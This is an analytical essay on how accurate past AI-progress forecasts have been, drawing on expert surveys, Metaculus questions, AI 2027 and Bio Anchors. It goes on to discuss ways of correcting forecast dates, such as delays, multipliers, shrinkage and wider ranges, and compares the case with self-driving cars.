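Narrower milestones make a better test because many have been reached. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. At least 24 randomly assigned respondents forecast each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that the milestone would be feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a set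 number of years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so these forecasts are about when AI could reach each milestone, whether or not anyone chose to pursue it.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared the experts' median year for a 50 per cent chance of each milestone with what AI had done so far. He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late, and concluded that the experts had no consistent bias. However, the accompanying table seems to contain eight that were too early, three of them by a year or less.

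That count included forecasts whose dates had not yet passed. All six late forecasts were for 2026, and in 2023 no forecast for 2026 could yet have proved too early. The forecast dates for 28 of the 32 milestones have now passed, which allows a fairer count. The table keeps Alexander's verdicts, restores the two extra early forecasts and adds two mathematical milestones that AI has reached since.

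| Forecast date | Milestones | Too early | On time | Too late | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024–2026 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| After 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The eight early forecasts include those for beating the best players of the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds, handling telephone banking as well as a human operator, and folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee. The six late forecasts for 2026 include those for transcribing speech, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions. AI reached these milestones in 2021 or 2022, four or five years sooner than forecast.

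Current AI can probably meet five of the 12 unsettled forecasts that have fallen due: translating as well as a fluent amateur, recognising an object after seeing one picture of it, reading aloud like a voice actor, and two milestones for writing pop songs. The translation forecast, for 2023, was roughly right, and the other four were probably right or too late. The remaining seven are harder to judge, and five of them involve games or robots, such as assembling any LEGO set. Graders can disagree even about games. Alexander marked superhuman play on all Atari games as unmet in 2023, although DeepMind's Agent57 program beat a standard human benchmark on 57 of them in 2020.

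If those four count as too late and the other seven as too early, the totals are 12 too late and 15 too early. That is still fairly even, but the errors differ in size. Six of those seven forecasts were for 2026, so they are only months too early so far.

The two largest errors are in mathematics. The researchers' median forecast was that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, in 2051. In November 2025, about 26 years before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90.

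The median forecast for AI routinely proving theorems publishable in top journals was 2066. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026, according to *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The milestone also requires AI to work autonomously and choose which theorems to prove, so a strict grader might not count it as met until a little later, but the forecast would probably still be decades too late.

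These results look like Amara's law when sorted by horizon. Forecasts of three to seven years were mostly too early and never too late, while all the known errors in forecasts of ten years or more were too late. The pattern may weaken as the unsettled milestones become clearer, because 11 of the 17 forecasts for 2024–2026 have no firm verdict. The two mathematical forecasts could be counted only because their events came before the forecast dates. The other two long-range forecasts, for deciphering a newly found language and writing a best-seller, remain open. The late forecasts also share a cause, since the language models behind most of these results improved on many tasks at once.

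Noisy guesses alone could produce the same pattern, as in the earlier invented example, but the researchers did know something about which tasks were harder. Levermore (2023) scored the same survey with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as one if the event happened and zero if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31.

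Levermore judged that ten milestones had been reached by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. These results are evidence against a general bias toward early or late forecasts, but they do not test Amara's law, which implies that short predicted waits are too short and long ones are too long.

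### Why the 2022 survey did worse

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts soon looked much too late. By 2023, according to Alexander, nine milestones had come sooner than their new median dates. None could yet have come later, because the earliest median date was 2024.

A better sign of error is that eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which respondents had given them a 10 per cent chance of arriving. If the forecasts were calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive that soon. Some had happened before the survey. Respondents expected that AI would first play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, but a program had already beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away.

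Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever year they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had given the same number of years both times. The habit caused little error in 2016, when moderately difficult tasks were about five to ten years away, but by 2022 AI could already do some of them.

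The mathematical forecasts did improve. The 2022 respondents moved the forecast for the Putnam milestone from 2051 to 2027 and the forecast for the theorem milestone from 2066 to 2037. The new dates were still too late, by about two and 11 years respectively, but they removed most of the original error.

### How wording moves the answers

The researchers' forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on which question they are asked. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers both questions again in 2022 and 2023, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50 per cent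 probability.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. Yet the answers to the task and occupation questions are about 70 to 100 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. People who got the occupation question had first considered several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

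Asking for a probability instead of a year also changes the forecast. In 2023, respondents who named the year by which every task had an even chance of being feasible gave a combined forecast of 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. Some milestones show the same effect. In 2016, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a song good enough to reach the American top forty gave a median answer of ten years, but those asked for the probability within ten years gave only 27.5 per cent.

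Alexander and Levermore both scored the answers given as years, which are usually earlier. Scoring the other answers would have made some early forecasts look better and some late ones worse. Grace and colleagues averaged the two versions because research on forecasting does not show which is more accurate.

Forecasts also depend on how human-level AI is defined. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 from an earlier survey, but that survey asked about machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, an easier standard to meet than outperforming everyone at every task. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers gave an even chance that AI could do every or almost every human task by 2060. Among researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the combined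 date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

Forecasts also vary with who is asked. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap is much larger than a correction of a few years for optimism or pessimism.

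### Benchmarks and mathematics contests

Forecasts of a number on a fixed date are easier to judge. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The questions covered dates from six months to more than six years ahead. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Leaving out unanswered questions matters less here than in a list of inventions, because a question about the best test score on a certain day gets an answer whether progress is fast or slow.

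The analysis used the full probability distribution of Metaculus's forecast for each question. If the forecasts were unbiased, the true value would fall above the median about as often as below it, and over all 69 questions it did. But the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though that error could easily be due to chance.

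The overall balance therefore hid errors in opposite directions. However, some of the non-benchmark questions were poor measures of AI progress, such as a group about supercomputers that scientists use mostly for simulations. The forecasts scored only a little better than chance on average, and they did not become noticeably less accurate at longer horizons. That comparison covers horizons of roughly one to two years, which are too short to test long-run forecasts.

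Forecasters in later tournaments also underestimated AI capabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other topics) how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). An unlikely event can happen even when the forecast was sound, but Wesney's *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that both groups also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

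The same thing happened in 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a new survey on 20 April, the longest task a model could complete 80 per cent of the time took a person 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report on the survey, gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress that the experts expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

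Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 predicted slower progress than occurred. The comparison covers one period of unusually fast progress, so it does not show that superforecasters are always too cautious about AI.

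Collections of bold claims give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 12 predictions by August 2026, and only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. The other four had predicted events too early, and included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. However, the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, which favours extreme ones, and several of the failed predictions were about employment or use rather than AI's performance on tests.

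### *AI 2027* and forecasts of revenue

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called that earlier scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" account of the four years that followed. His assessment is not independent, because he worked on the new scenario.

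The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. At that rate, a development predicted to take a year would take about 18 months, making the forecast roughly six months too early.

The authors got 65 per cent by averaging the grades by category, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual grades instead gives 75 per cent. Their forecast of the length of coding tasks could be on schedule or about 50 per cent too fast, depending on whether it is compared with their model or with a graph they had drawn incorrectly.

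The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, about four months later than predicted.

Participants in a separate survey about 2025, run by the website AI Digest, also overestimated the SWE-bench score, forecasting 88 per cent when the result was 81. Their other benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But they predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' actual revenue. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that they overestimated public attention to AI.

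The researchers Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made a similar mistake. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews found that their predictions for 2025 were very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated revenue. Matthews also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who forecast in 2024 that AI infrastructure investment would be $520 billion in 2026. The actual total was on track to reach $650 billion to $700 billion.

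| Forecasts | Capability | Economic measures | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions from 2019 | Too low | Slightly too high | Computing power and papers too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute, for 2026 | Too low | None | None |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | About right | Revenue too low | Public attention too high |
| Cotra and Wildeford, for 2025 | About right | Revenue too low | None |
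| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Mostly too high | Revenue slightly too low, valuation too high | Speed-up of AI research too high |

Amara's law predicts that forecasts this short will be too optimistic. Most of these were not, and the exceptions came from people who already expected AI to advance very quickly. The revenue results also conflict with Greenstein's explanation based on economic frictions. Frictions held back self-driving cars, but chatbots and coding tools reach customers over the internet, without new vehicles or a permit for each city. Revenue is only a partial measure of adoption, though, because a company can pay for AI long before it reorganises work around it. The scenario's forecasters also found that AI was speeding up research by less than they had predicted.

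### Revisions are not errors

*Biological Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, put the median date for AI able to do everything a person can at about 2052. Two years later, Cotra moved it to 2040. The revision shows that Cotra came to think 2052 was too late, but not that the first forecast was wrong by 12 years, since either date, or neither, could still prove right. Even without news, a forecast should change somewhat over time, because each year that passes without human-level AI rules out the earliest possible dates.

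The inputs to a forecast can still be checked. Cotra used the human brain and other biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. She also estimated how quickly developers would be able to afford it, based on growing budgets, cheaper chips, and better algorithms that do more with the same computation.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms improved by about 200 per cent a year rather than the roughly 30 per cent Cotra expected. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of an image-recognition task, where the easy improvements had already been made, and had admitted to spending the least time on this part of the model.

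Counting some smaller errors in the same direction, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold Cotra forecast. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Putting the newer figures into researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model moves the median to 2030. So Cotra underestimated the speed of progress up to 2025. Whether 2052 was too late also depends on how much computation is required, which nobody knows yet.

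Large swings back and forth can also signal poor forecasts before the outcome is known. Metaculus users' median date for an early form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model, in 2020. It then rose by some 15 years and dropped again in April 2022, after Google published a larger model. Alexander could find almost no reason for the rise. If forecasters cut 20 years from an estimate and then restore most of them without new evidence, at least one of their estimates must have been poor, although the swings do not show which one.

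The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have also moved in both directions. They became later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027. On this measure, the scenario looked too late by November, after looking too early in January. METR's estimate is uncertain, however, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times the earlier speed.

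Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The medians would be later without this assumption, which excludes the possibility that it takes longer or never happens. The panel underestimated coding ability in the short run, which is some reason to suspect that its long-run dates are too late. But the two questions are very different, and skill at long software tasks may be only a small part of what all these occupations require.

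Experts who follow the field closely also disagree. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel instead expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040.

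These forecasts are closer than their dates suggest. Patel's 2030 forecast is for AI that matches the best experts, while Erdil's 2040 forecast is for AI that automates all work, presumably including physical jobs. Both could be right if AI matches the best experts in 2030 and the remaining work takes another ten years to automate. If AI still trails the best experts in 2031, Patel's forecast will have been too early, but Erdil's median date will still be nine years away.

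## Corrections an AI timeline forecaster could apply

Someone who has to plan around dates like Patel's and Erdil's can use them as they stand or adjust them first. For example, they could add a fixed delay, multiply the predicted wait, move near dates later and distant dates earlier, or shrink the predicted wait towards the usual one for similar technologies. They could also keep the date but widen the range around it, give separate dates for capability and deployment, or give less weight to predictions from people who gain from early dates.

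Suppose a forecaster's median dates in December 2026 are December 2032 for one AI milestone and December 2066 for another, 6 and 40 years away. The last row of the table uses an assumed typical wait of 16 years, with half the weight on a log scale, as in the earlier invented example.

| Correction | 6-year median | 40-year median |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only a wider range | 6 years (December 2032) | 40 years (December 2066) |
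| Fixed delay of three years | 9 years (December 2035) | 43 years (December 2069) |
| Doubling | 12 years (December 2038) | 80 years (December 2106) |
| Shrinkage | 9.8 years (late 2036) | 25.3 years (early 2052) |

The shrinkage figures are √(16 × 6) and √(16 × 40). For the nearer milestone, doubling and shrinkage both give a later date, and the results differ by about two years. For the distant one, doubling gives a later date and shrinkage gives an earlier one, and the results are almost 55 years apart.

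### No correction, a delay or a multiplier

Making no correction is a reasonable default for forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI found that forecasters predicted most of the 2025 scores fairly accurately. There is much less evidence for leaving a 40-year forecast uncorrected, because hardly any AI forecasts that long have reached their target dates.

Doubling the predicted wait would have improved researchers' 2018 self-driving forecasts, when measured against service in ten cities. But it would have made many AI forecasts worse. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in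 mathematics in about 2054. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the central claim of one such problem, in November 2026. The survey forecast was already about 28 years too late, and doubling the wait would have moved it to 2084.

A multiplier can also be less than one. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) argues that people repeatedly underestimate AI because of "exponential blindness". Its example is a paper claiming that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete was about to level off. On the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. Those releases are evidence against an immediate plateau, but not against a later one. In Levermore's broader test of the 2016 survey, either multiplying or dividing every wait by 1.5 made the forecasts worse.

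The AI Futures Project instead estimates a multiplier from actual events. Its forecasters write a detailed scenario, later measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and stretch or compress the remaining timeline to match. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over all coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the date to late 2027. The project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the date to mid-2028.

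That correction did not last. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. At 75 per cent, AI would take over coding in mid-2027. By November, AI was speeding up research by more than the scenario had predicted for that date. These comparisons use different measures, but a forecaster who adopted 65 per cent at the start of the year would have needed to revise it twice. A constant multiplier is especially risky if AI accelerates its own development, because the pace then changes during the forecast period.

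### Different corrections for near and distant dates

Taken literally, Amara's law implies that forecasters should move near dates later and distant dates earlier. A simple rule might add half to every wait under 15 years (Ridley's crossover point) and cut a third from every longer one. A 14-year forecast would then become 21 years and a 16-year forecast would become less than 11, so the rule would reverse the order of two events that the forecaster had placed two years apart.

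Shrinkage avoids this problem because the correction gradually falls to zero as a forecast approaches the typical wait. The typical wait then marks the crossover between "short" and "long", so forecasters don't have to rely on a proverb to define it.

Shrinking the forecasts in the 2016 survey of AI researchers towards 16 years has mixed results. It moves the forecast for winning the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to about 2040, which is better but still some 14 years too late. It worsens the forecasts for the six milestones that AI reached in 2021 or 2022, moving them from 2026 to about 2029. For the self-driving forecasts from 2018, it lengthens the predicted waits from 1.5, 2 and 4 years to 4.9, 5.7 and 8 years, all closer to the eight years that service in ten cities took.

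Todd's forecasts show how shrinkage can fail. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would continue on the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, and Todd often chose a figure about halfway between them. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so these forecasts were too slow. The compromise was still sensible given what anyone knew at the time, and one period of fast progress doesn't show that such compromises usually fail.

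### What counts as a similar case

The typical wait of 16 years is invented, and no dataset contains a real figure. A real one would be the median time from forecast to arrival for the kind of milestone people make such forecasts about. A forecaster might choose four years if they compare a new AI milestone with the test scores and language tasks of the past decade, or 64 if they compare it with human-level AI, which still hasn't arrived 69 years after Simon and Newell made their predictions.

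The weight is just as uncertain. As derived earlier, it depends on how much true waits vary and how noisy the forecasts are, and researchers have not measured either for AI milestones. The next table uses weights of 0.5 and 0.8. The higher weight suits better-informed forecasters.

| Typical wait | Weight on the forecast | 6-year median becomes | 40-year median becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.5 | 4.9 years | 12.6 years |
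| 4 years | 0.8 | 5.5 years | 25.2 years |
| 16 years | 0.5 | 9.8 years | 25.3 years |
| 16 years | 0.8 | 7.3 years | 33.3 years |
| 64 years | 0.5 | 19.6 years | 50.6 years |
| 64 years | 0.8 | 9.6 years | 43.9 years |

The corrected date for the nearer milestone ranges from late 2031 to mid-2046, depending on the reference class. The direction of the correction can also change. A typical wait of four years moves the 6-year forecast earlier, while one of 64 years moves the 40-year forecast later. Forecasters can therefore get almost any answer if they choose the reference class after seeing the results, so they should choose it before calculating. If several reasonable classes give very different dates, forecasters should widen their range rather than pick one class.

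### Allowing for delay twice

A correction estimated from raw forecasts is too large for someone who has already adjusted their forecast. For example, in 2025 the *AI 2027* team's model gave a date of December 2028 for AI that codes better than the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, one of the team's forecasters, put his own median at 2030 because the model probably had flaws that nobody had noticed.

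In April 2025, the model's date was about 3.7 years away and Lifland's was about 5.2, taking 2030 to mean the middle of the year. Lifland had therefore already multiplied the model's wait by 1.4. A reader who doubled Lifland's wait to allow for unexpected problems would have multiplied the model's by 2.8 and arrived at late 2035. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland again chose a later date than the model's, but by a smaller margin, because the new model was better tested.

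Forecasters can also apply the same correction twice in the other direction, toward earlier dates. Todd reports that he had fixed the main causes of the slow forecasts by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Moving their new forecasts earlier because the old ones were too slow would repeat a correction they have already made, at least in part.

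Forecasters sometimes leave delays out on purpose. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead decided that their dates would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A reader who thinks such intervention is likely should add time for it, because the dates don't already include that delay. Forecasters can help by listing the delays they have included, so that readers add only the others.

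### Wider ranges and dates that pass

Widening the range without moving the median allows for error in both directions. Suppose the 6-year forecast is log-normal, with about a two-in-three chance that the event happens in 3 to 12 years. It then has a 16 per cent chance of happening within three years and a 4 per cent chance of taking more than 20. If the two-in-three range widens to 1.5 to 24 years, these chances rise to 31 and 19 per cent. The median is still December 2032, but anyone who needs three years to prepare is almost twice as likely to be too late.

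A forecaster could widen their ranges, because past ranges have often been too narrow. After the 2022 survey of AI researchers, for example, some milestones arrived earlier than forecast. More recently, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had a model that put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent.

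Brendan Halstead, their co-author, had already widened his range in August. The model gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would take over coding by January 2030 and a nearly 90 per cent chance by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. If both forecasts are log-normal, the change moves the median only about six months later, so it mostly adds uncertainty.

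The width of the range also determines how far the median should move when its date passes without the event. If the event hasn't happened by December 2032 and there is no other news, the forecaster should rule out the dates that have passed and take the median of the remaining distribution. The new median is 3.6 years later (mid-2036) with the narrower range and 9.3 years later (early 2042) with the wider one. Having to make this change doesn't show that the original forecast was poor, because a calibrated forecaster's median date passes without the event half the time.

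A missed date is also evidence about whose forecasts to trust, but usually weak evidence. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes losing about a dozen even-odds bets that self-driving taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. In 2016 he had given this a 60 per cent chance. The miss therefore had a probability of 0.4 on his forecast, against 0.9 for a sceptic who had given the taxis a 10 per cent chance, a ratio of 2.25. Someone who had trusted both equally should afterwards put about 31 per cent weight on Christiano's view, down from 50.

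Christiano drew a similar lesson. Looking back, he saw 30 to 40 per cent as the probability that seemed right for 2016, and 10 per cent as about as unreasonable as 60. He took the lost bets as a small reason to trust sceptical starting points somewhat more. In July 2023 his new median was January 2026, two and a half years away. On either version of the ten-city milestone, this forecast was too early by at most about nine months. Doubling the two and a half years as a penalty for the lost bets would have given July 2028.

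### Accuracy at longer horizons

Data from forecasting websites don't provide a ready-made correction. A study posted on an online forum examined 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, where anyone can record the probability of an event, and 798 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On both sites, events happened less often than forecasters predicted, and the gap grew with the time until the question was settled. But PredictionBook's Brier scores improved with horizon, from 0.162 for predictions settled within a year to 0.140 for those that took more than five years, probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future.

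The PredictionBook study fitted a formula to half of its data and tested it on the rest. For predictions more than five years ahead, the formula multiplies the stated probability by 0.86 and subtracts 11 percentage points. A forecast of 50 per cent becomes 32 per cent, but one of 10 per cent becomes an impossible −2 per cent. The study advises treating its formulas with caution. It was meant to alert people to common mistakes, not to give them a formula for adjusting long-term forecasts.

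Another reason for caution is that only 1,369 of the PredictionBook predictions took more than five years to settle, and they covered topics ranging from oil prices to politics. The study also measured a prediction's horizon by when it was settled rather than by its deadline. If someone predicted in 2010 that an event would happen by 2020 and it happened in 2011, the prediction counts as short-range. This leaves many early successes out of the long-range group, which could make forecasters look more overoptimistic at long range than they were.

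### Separate dates for capability and deployment

A forecaster who gives a single date for "AI" may apply the wrong correction, because evidence of slow adoption is little help in predicting when a system will first work. Driverless cars took 11 years to get from their first passenger trip on public roads to service in ten cities.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, separates these steps in slides for the World Bank: a new method has to become a product, individuals have to adopt it, and organisations then have to adapt to it, as factories did to electricity. Forecasters need a separate measure for each stage. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

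Performance on real work can lag behind performance on tests, even inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If task length doubles every five to seven months, a factor of 33 is a lag of about two to three years. Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the lag could lengthen.

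These gaps justify giving two dates, but they do not show that deployment forecasts need an extra delay. Forecasters may already expect adoption to be slow, and some have expected it to be slower than it was. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison thought AI would assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

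### Discounting people who gain from early dates

Companies' dates for self-driving cars were mostly too early, so it seems prudent to move a forecast later when the forecaster has a commercial interest. For AI, recent experience suggests a modest adjustment. In Todd's comparison, doubling the time company leaders predicted would have been about right, and relying on superforecasters or the public instead would have been worse.

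People in an industry can also privately disagree with its announcements. Christiano spoke to three people who worked on self-driving cars, and all three thought a 50% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 was far too high. The discount should therefore apply to launch promises, not to everything an insider says. Forecasters can have non-commercial interests too. Lifland and colleagues sell no AI models, but they use their early dates to argue for an urgent pause in development. This doesn't make the dates wrong, but it is a reason to check them as carefully as a company's.

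Sometimes a forecaster can discount a biased figure and still use the trend. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast at coding, and seven months later they estimated four times. The estimated added speed rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase. If employees exaggerated the added speed by the same factor both times, the true increase would also be twelvefold. The increase would be overstated only if the exaggeration grew.

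Kokotajlo discounted the figures in roughly this way in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. He set the current speed at 2 instead of the employees' figure of 4. He assumed that the added speed (the amount above 1) doubles every five months and that AI could take over coding once engineers were 20 times as fast. The added speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. With the employees' figure, it has to grow only from 3 to 19, which takes 13 months and gives September 2027, so the discount delays the forecast date by about eight months.

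### Self-driving cars as a guide to AI

People who expect AI to take longer often point to self-driving cars. In the most direct version of this argument, Brooks says that human-level AI should be able to drive, so it must be at least as hard to build as a self-driving car. He cited Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years for self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that human-level AI was close.

This works only for AI that can do everything a person can. Christiano points out that driving could be as hard for a machine as engineering or science, or harder, because humans evolved to perceive and react quickly. AI might therefore automate research before it can drive everywhere. It has already proved major theorems, while no car on sale can drive itself everywhere.

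In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Knight Columbia, Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI in consequential decisions lags decades behind invention for safety reasons, because it is hard to anticipate everything that could go wrong. A tool for detecting sepsis, for instance, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars improved in a loop, as better software let them drive in harder conditions, which produced better data for improving the software again. This took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe, whereas a game-playing program can complete such a loop in hours.

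Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, emphasises rare failures. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he recalled a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo car about a decade earlier. He described what followed as a "march of nines", in which going from 90 to 99 per cent reliability takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in five years. At that rate, a system would take seven to ten years to go from 90 to 99.999 per cent. Karpathy expects the same difficulty in serious software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data.

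Christiano thinks most jobs are more forgiving than driving. Driving is mostly easy, but the driver can't make a mistake in the rare, dangerous moments, whereas programmers can test and check their code before anyone uses it. He still took a general lesson from the lost bets, that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than it looks from outside.

Regulation is a less certain part of the analogy. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that authorities can halt a service overnight. But in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former adviser to the US road safety agency links automotive AI to at least 25 US deaths and complains that the federal government failed to act after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. So strict national rules can't explain most of the delay.

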